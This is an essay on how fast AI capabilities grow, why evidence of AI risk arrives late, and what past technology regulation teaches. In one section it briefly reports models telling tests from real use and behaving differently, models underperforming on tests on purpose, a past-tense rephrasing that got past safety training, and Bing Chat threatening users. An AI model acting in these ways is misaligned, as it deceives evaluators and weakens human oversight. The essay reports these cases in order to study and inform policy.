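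Even a single doubling in the speed of AI progress is a serious problem for policy. If a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at the new one. A rule that takes three years to write and enforce would then take effect a year after the capability arrives instead of a year before.

### Benchmarks and the workplace

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do at work. Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' research tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September, Naam infers a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal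 horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening.

METR agrees that such a gap exists, and its method page describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate Naam chose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished employees' tasks without human help. Putting METR's curve through the middle of each task-length range gives approximate horizons.

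| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the workplace horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slightly more slowly than METR's. At 80% success, it hardly changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they fall well below the shortest tasks in the data, but they are close to Naam's. So Naam seems right about work that must be reliable without supervision. For work where someone checks the results and discards the failures, the benchmarks overstate the horizon but are a fair guide to how fast it is growing.

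Some of the remaining gap may come from how companies measure task length. A task that takes a newcomer a day might take an experienced employee an hour, so METR's hours and OpenAI's hours are not quite comparable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's staff now give agents increasingly complex tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improved. Critics also told Naam that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of requests cannot succeed, no model can reach the 80% threshold at any task length.

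Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The public cannot test this because Anthropic has not released comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for withholding it. OpenAI takes a position between the two sides. It believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many other bottlenecks.

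### The argument from slow adoption

Another response to the time-horizon chart is that AI is progressing rapidly but most of its effects will arrive more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, train staff and establish who is responsible for mistakes. It is slowest where errors are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence before they trust a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to electrification, when factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around it, which took decades.

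If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of AI's impact will come only as fast as institutions adapt, and policymakers have much more time than a doubling time of 3.6 months suggests. OpenAI's figures give the argument some support. According to EconoTimes, its agents succeeded in October at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company that wanted to replace a whole job would have to wait until agents improved at the part of the job they do worst, or reorganise the work.

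However, adoption can be fast where the developer is also the customer. An AI company doesn't need approval from a hospital or regulator to use its newest model in its own research, and it has a strong incentive to do so. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Where adoption is slow, policymakers have more time, but regulators can be slow too. If adoption and regulation both take ten years, the regulation can still be late.

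The argument is more reassuring for some risks than for others. Job losses, overreliance on AI advice and the gradual handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe all require many people or organisations to use AI. Governments can watch these risks develop, though the data may lag, and can regulate the employers and hospitals that adopt AI. These risks also depend on AI being reliable, since few organisations would hand over important work to a system that fails half the time.

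Other risks need only a capable model and very few users. A criminal group that uses AI to find weaknesses in software doesn't have to wait for institutions to change. It can also tolerate many failures if one attempt in a hundred works, so the 50% horizon may understate what it could do. Biological weapons are a less clear case, because an attacker with AI help would still need materials and laboratory skill, but this risk doesn't require widespread adoption either. Loss of control over a system could begin inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. For that risk, policymakers who count their lead time from a model's public release may already have lost part of it.

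## Why does understanding often come after the best time to act?

Faster lawmaking helps only if governments know what to require, and with a new technology they often find out late. David Collingridge, a specialist in technology policy at Aston University in Britain, gave the best-known explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

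Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the damage is easy to measure, but the car is very hard to change.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment resembles the lock-in that made railways so hard to remove. Refineries, roads and suburbs, for example, adapted to the petrol car and would have to change if it did. Groups also come to depend on a technology and then resist controls on it, as Parson emphasises in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of risk regulation.

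Forecasts can worsen entrenchment through what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe it in electricity supply. Planners fear shortages, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it. This seems to confirm the forecast, and saving energy still looks riskier than building, so the planners build again.

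Collingridge thought a technology was hardest to correct if it took a long time to build, came in large units, required a lot of capital and needed specialised infrastructure. AI is a mixed case by this standard. Developers replace their models every few months, but data centres have all of these features, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them. A small number of models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault after release can disrupt many users at once.

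### Collingridge's advice and its critics

Collingridge did not expect better prediction to solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Many small power stations are better than a few giant ones, for example, because a design flaw wastes less money and leaves more alternatives. Small stations lose the economies of scale, however, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

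Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. If no one in 1908 could predict air pollution from cars, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it or decide how much to spend on being able to correct it, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy adds that people who were completely ignorant would have no reason to prefer a flexible option to any other. In practice, foresight comes in degrees, so Croy recommends developing a variety of options, including some that are easy to correct.

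Croy is right that ignorance doesn't show what flexibility is worth. But people can often tell whether a decision is reversible without knowing what will go wrong. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. This is clear on the day of release, whatever the model turns out to do. Publishing the weights also lets many more researchers study the model, so the same decision can improve knowledge of the model while reducing control over it.

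Other critics object to the view of technology behind the dilemma. They read Collingridge as saying that a technology follows its own fixed course outside society, and that people can only redirect it at the start or struggle with it at the end. Collingridge replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional sides. If the critics are right that engineers, users and officials shape a technology throughout its development, there is a long middle period in which people have some knowledge and some control. This makes the dilemma less absolute but doesn't remove it, since both the knowledge and the control may be inadequate when a decision is due.

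Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, particularly on how experts and established interests protect their favoured technologies from criticism. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence. They add that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes quickly.

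History counts against the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. Parson observes that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may emit a pollutant that chemists have studied for decades, so regulators can predict the pollutant's effects without understanding the process. In civil aviation, rare disasters are poorly understood, but a few competent organisations run the system and have built precautions throughout it.

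Parson finds control hardest when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name covers many different technologies. Parson gives artificial intelligence as an example of the last, and many of its risks also depend on how people use it, so the dilemma is likely to be severe for AI.

### The evidence dilemma

In AI policy, people usually call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The January 2025 edition used the same term and put the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make some risks impossible to mitigate.

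Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, a rule can also become hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that detailed requirements for an emerging technology may freeze early assumptions into law. Such requirements may also protect large companies, which can afford to comply and then have a reason to defend the rule. When ChatGPT exposed a weakness in the draft AI Act, EU lawmakers avoided some of these problems because they had not yet adopted the text.

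### Why evidence about AI arrives late

Some evidence about a model is unavailable until the model exists, because developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do before they train it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, so researchers had to study that risk through theory, modelling and laboratory experiments. Even when a model exists, testers cannot try everything its users will try. For example, researchers found they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

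Other harms take years to appear. Early studies suggest relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, but it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment from lasting damage without following the same people for a long time. This is especially hard with children, whose habits are still forming. By the time a five-year study of schoolchildren ends, the products they used at the start will be obsolete.

For rare disasters, the clearest evidence of risk may be the disaster itself. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that these successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39% of the time.

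People can learn about a disaster before it happens if smaller failures have the same causes, which is why aviation authorities track minor incidents carefully. AI companies have less reason to share their own incidents. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what caused it, according to Casper and colleagues.

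Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't, including what data they used, what went wrong in training and how unreleased models perform. This can limit an inquiry even when the developer cooperates, as it did when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of the company. Some of the missing information could be useful for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous biology, but outsiders can't check whether a developer has done this without knowing what the data contained. Independent researchers can't afford to repeat the training either, since it costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

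Some information may not exist even inside the company. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that businesses should avoid writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court.

Testing, which was meant to fill some of these gaps, has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. In experiments, some models have also performed below their true ability on tests.

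A safety test is less informative if dangerous models can detect it and behave well. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of these models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the models the test would have caught detect it and behave well, that chance rises to about 6%. If all of them do, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test, so the test has provided no information.

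Tests can mislead even without such detection. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores barely changed.

### How well have experts foreseen AI progress?

If evidence comes late, governments might rely on forecasts. Experts have often been wrong about AI, though, and not always in the same direction.

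On 14 January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the figure because progress might have sped up. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. At least some of the time, it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. On 5 March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

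That revision may have gone too far. In METR's November update, the strongest models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, well above Cotra's January median but far below 100 hours. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. Still, a well-informed expert's central estimate more than quadrupled in seven weeks, and it is not clear that the new estimate was more accurate.

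Larger comparisons show that forecasters tended to underestimate AI, at least until recently. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI performance on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that actual scores were near the top of the range that AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events in general) had thought possible. In its account, the superforecasters missed by the most and, unlike machine-learning researchers, did not improve in the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead describes the experts as doing worse than the forecasters, but both papers report that progress beat expectations.

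A 2022 tournament on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, provides a broader test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But on AI, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

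More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Cotra's forecasts for 2025, reviewed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

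The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, marking 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Many of the wrong predictions were probably overestimates, since a prediction that something will happen within a year fails if it happens later. The predictions may also have been unusually bold.

The underestimates in these records come mostly from a few years and a few benchmarks, so they don't justify adding a fixed amount to every forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) finds that the historical data depend heavily on a few sources, and that benchmark changes can make old and new scores hard to compare.

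Benchmark forecasts are also a poor test of whether anyone can predict a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, and these all concern the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against.

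### How much evidence should policy require?

If nobody can estimate these risks well, one response is to wait for stronger proof before regulating. Casper and colleagues oppose this view and quote several people who hold versions of it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on advanced AI models, partly because there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

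It is reasonable to ask about marginal risk. If a criminal can already find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting a chatbot deprives other people of useful answers and prevents little crime. A government that never compares a new technology with what is already available could impose large burdens for no benefit.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Researchers can easily see when a chatbot insults a group of people, and developers can train it to stop. The chatbot may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to measure. A study they cite found that the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers overwhelmingly concerned performance, and far less often ethics or users' rights. AI companies also fund and produce much of the research, so they influence the evidence that governments would use to regulate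 them.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A later note said that some affiliations were missing but did not list them.

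The missing disclosures are a good reason to examine the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison has a similar weakness, since a demand for proof can be a sensible request as well as a delaying tactic. A stronger argument against demanding proof is that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that needs proof of danger before it can require disclosure may never get that proof.

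Casper and colleagues propose a solution that distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food policy, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they regard it as a reason to adopt a process rule that produces information.

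They list fifteen such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, give independent assessors access, monitor use after release and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, a government AI institute. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have since introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, but that it is too early to know how useful these rules are.

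The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and they also want a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that the article gives regulators no particular role in these measures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Casado is further away, because he would delay any new regime until the marginal risk was clear.

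Another dispute is over the burden on companies. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments and continuous monitoring. Casper and colleagues respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out more demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This suggests that the largest developers can afford them, but is little evidence that smaller ones can. Companies may also fear that the information they provide will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary.

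Rules that make companies produce evidence would help most where the information already exists and companies withhold it. They could also make companies record dangers that lawyers would prefer them not to write down. But a disclosure law can't reveal how an unbuilt system will behave, or show within two years an effect that takes ten to appear. A compulsory test is also no more reliable than a voluntary one if the model can detect it. These rules have their own policy lag, so if the lead time is short, a government may have to decide on restrictions before the first reports arrive.

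## How much did societies know when they acted on earlier risks?

Governments have restricted some technologies before anyone could show that they caused harm, and left others on sale for decades after doctors had begun recording deaths from them. The table compares seven cases. An action counts as binding if it is a law, a treaty obligation or a condition on public money, so voluntary pauses do not count.

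| Risk | First credible warning | What nobody knew | First binding action | When the science became firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | whether CFCs were destroying ozone, and how fast | 1975, Oregon law on spray cans; 1978, US ban | 1987 to 1988 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | whether altered bacteria could spread disease | 1976, conditions on US research grants | late 1970s |
| Nuclear arms race | 1945 | how soon other countries would have the bomb | 1963, partial test ban; 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 |
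| Climate change | 1979 | how much warming to expect | 1992, treaty without limits; 1997, first limits | 1995 to 2007, for the human cause |
| Asbestos | 1898 | how many workers would fall ill, and with what | 1931, British dust rules | 1930 for lung scarring; 1955 to 1960 for cancer |
| Smoking | 1950 | how smoke causes cancer | 1965, US warning labels | 1964 at the latest |
| Mirror life | 2024 | whether it could evade immune systems | 2026, US funding ban | not yet |

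The starting dates involve some judgement. Those for asbestos and ozone come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of fourteen hazards. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about climate change in 1965, and counting from then would make the delay fourteen years longer.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went into spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

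Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The case rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, as CFC manufacturers pointed out. Even so, Oregon banned CFC spray cans in 1975, and the US government banned most of them in 1978, four years after the paper. Spray cans were a large share of American CFC use and the easiest part to give up, since a pump or another propellant did the same job. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans and a cap on production capacity.

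Over the next few years the danger seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, but only 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A government that adjusted its policy to each new estimate would have relaxed it just before the worst news. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted.

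Scientists disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Some suspected that chlorine was reacting on the surface of ice clouds, a process the 1974 theory had not included, while others suspected a change in the winds or the solar cycle. NASA flew aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone was low exactly where chlorine monoxide was high. One of the decisive flights took place on 16 September, the day diplomats adopted the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of the talks because nobody could explain it.

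The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That cut would have been too small to stop chlorine from accumulating. But the negotiators had also agreed to review the science at least every four years, and to let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts for all members without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the members changed the 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

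The 1978 ban is a better example of acting without proof than the Montreal Protocol, which people often cite. By 1987, governments had thirteen years of research on the basic chemistry and knew of an unexplained ozone hole over Antarctica. They were confident that chlorine destroys ozone, but uncertain about the size of the danger and what was happening over Antarctica. Although the protocol succeeded, it came late for the ozone layer. CFCs last for decades in the air, and a 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

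### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join genes from different organisms and put the result, recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments the group found most worrying, which would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, but experiments judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weakened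 bacteria that would die outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines that bound any laboratory it funded.

Evidence soon suggested that recombinant DNA experiments were less dangerous than feared. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. In 1979 NIH researchers put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

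The original rules were therefore stricter than the danger required, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret it. The mistake did fairly little harm, though. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by altered bacteria. NIH's power to revise its own guidelines also helped. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. Undoing such a law would have required another act of Congress.

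Asilomar was an unusually easy case. The people who understood the risk were also doing the work, most of them depended on a few public funders, and hardly any companies were involved yet. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply the new methods to weapons, and no agreement among university scientists could have stopped it.

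### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Governments had little doubt about the harm nuclear weapons could do. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, a committee of physicists in Chicago under James Franck warned the US government that other countries would build the bomb within a few years, and urged international control to prevent an arms race. Hiroshima then showed everyone what the weapon did, but the committee had made its prediction without that evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to argue that governments can rely on sound theory before any harm has happened.

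In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

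The main unknown was how long the American monopoly on nuclear weapons would last. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the wartime bomb project, thought it might last twenty years, but it lasted four. A better estimate might have made American officials more willing to compromise, but it would not have settled who had to disarm first, which was a problem of trust.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and came into force in 1970, when five countries already had the bomb. It left existing weapons in place, but other countries promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though American promises of protection also gave allies such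 as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. The treaty came far too late to meet the timing condition for preventing an arms race, but early enough to meet it for limiting the number of countries involved.

Climate change is the case where an important scientific number stayed uncertain longest. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how far the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Models from two research groups gave roughly 2°C and 4°C. The panel widened this range by half a degree at each end, to 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

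In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave the same range as Charney's panel had in 1979. It did not narrow the likely range until 2021, when it gave 2.5°C to 4°C. Anyone who had proposed in 1979 to wait until the range was half as wide would have waited 42 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the scientists, because the IPCC attached a probability to its range and Charney's panel did not. Scientists had also learned much else in that time, most importantly that people were causing the warming. The IPCC found a "discernible human influence" in 1995 and called a human cause "very likely" in 2007.

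Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, before the IPCC had detected a human influence on the climate, although the treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. The range was the same in 2015 as in 1992, so a better estimate of it cannot explain why governments promised more.

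Bommasani and colleagues draw a different lesson from climate policy. They argue that independent checks on what oil companies knew could have helped governments decide better, since the companies' own simulations predicted serious harm. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see company research, but lack of access explains only part of the delay, because Charney's report was independent, public and written for the US government.

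### Asbestos and tobacco

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The fibres lodge in the lungs and cause scarring called asbestosis. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers believed the danger enough to refuse to sell life insurance to asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis in about a quarter of the workers it examined, and in a much larger share of those with long service.

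Britain brought in rules on dust the following year, but they covered the factories that made asbestos products and left out most of the people who used them, such as builders, shipyard workers and insulation fitters. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and some of their patients had lived near the mines but never worked in them. Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999, 101 years after Deane's report and about 40 years after the evidence on cancer was strong.

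Several things made delay easy. Asbestos was cheap and fireproof, and it protected people from a danger they could see. Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after exposure, so companies could describe the conditions behind each year's deaths as things of the past. The same interval made delay very harmful, because a ban could not help people who had already breathed the dust. In terms of the timing condition, the recognition stage was short for insurers and very long for governments, and decades passed before any measure reduced the number of deaths.

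Cigarettes followed a similar course after 1950, when studies in Britain and the United States found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies overwhelmed independent research when lawmakers might have acted. They add that weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. The US labelling law of 1965, for example, required a mild warning on each packet and barred the states from requiring a stronger one. An early rule can therefore slow policy if its main effect is to block better rules.

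### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. *Mirror life* would be an organism built wholly from the opposite forms. None exists, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one, because it proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip together. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

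In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against trying to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as a glove fits only one hand, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics, and the viruses and microbes that kill bacteria in nature, might fail for the same reason. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If they spread, they might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody would have a way to remove them from the environment, so the first escape could be irreversible.

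Experts were slow to see the danger of mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces the first published warning to 1992. Yet *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when *WIRED* asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he initially replied that they could not infect us. Church later signed the 2024 warning. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Biologists had understood the underlying chemistry for generations, but no one made a thorough attempt to work out the consequences until 2024.

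The danger from mirror life is still a prediction. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against it, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test how immune systems respond, and says they could do this without building anything that brings mirror life closer. So researchers could get some of the missing knowledge in advance at little risk, as they could for recombinant DNA.

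Scientific bodies have mostly supported the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a German government advisory committee independently examined the analysis and endorsed its main findings, and that several scientists who once hoped to make mirror bacteria now oppose doing so. A 2025 conference at Asilomar, held fifty years after the original, issued a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders announced they would not pay for such work, but none of these positions binds researchers who have other funding.

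The United States Government (2026) issued the first binding measure on 20 July, nineteen months after the warning. Its policy on high-risk biology bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, and scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work of this kind would require a new statute. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

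The mirror-life ban is one footnote in a policy that mainly concerns experiments on ordinary germs, and most of the criticism is about those experiments. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said in a statement that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases. The article on Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. If a later government withdrew the policy for these reasons, the mirror-life ban would end too.

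Scientists agree much less about where restrictions should begin. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A roundtable described in the UK Government's *Mirror life* therefore stressed the difference between mirror components and organisms that can reproduce. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, falls between the two. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build one.

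Mirror life is an easier case than most because the lead time is long and society would lose little by holding back. According to WHO, mirror bacteria offer few benefits that chemists could not get in other ways. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that their creation is ten to thirty years away, the same range as in the 2024 analysis. Five of the six treaties dated above took less than ten years from the first negotiating session to entry into force, so a treaty could take effect before anyone creates mirror bacteria, even on the shortest estimate.

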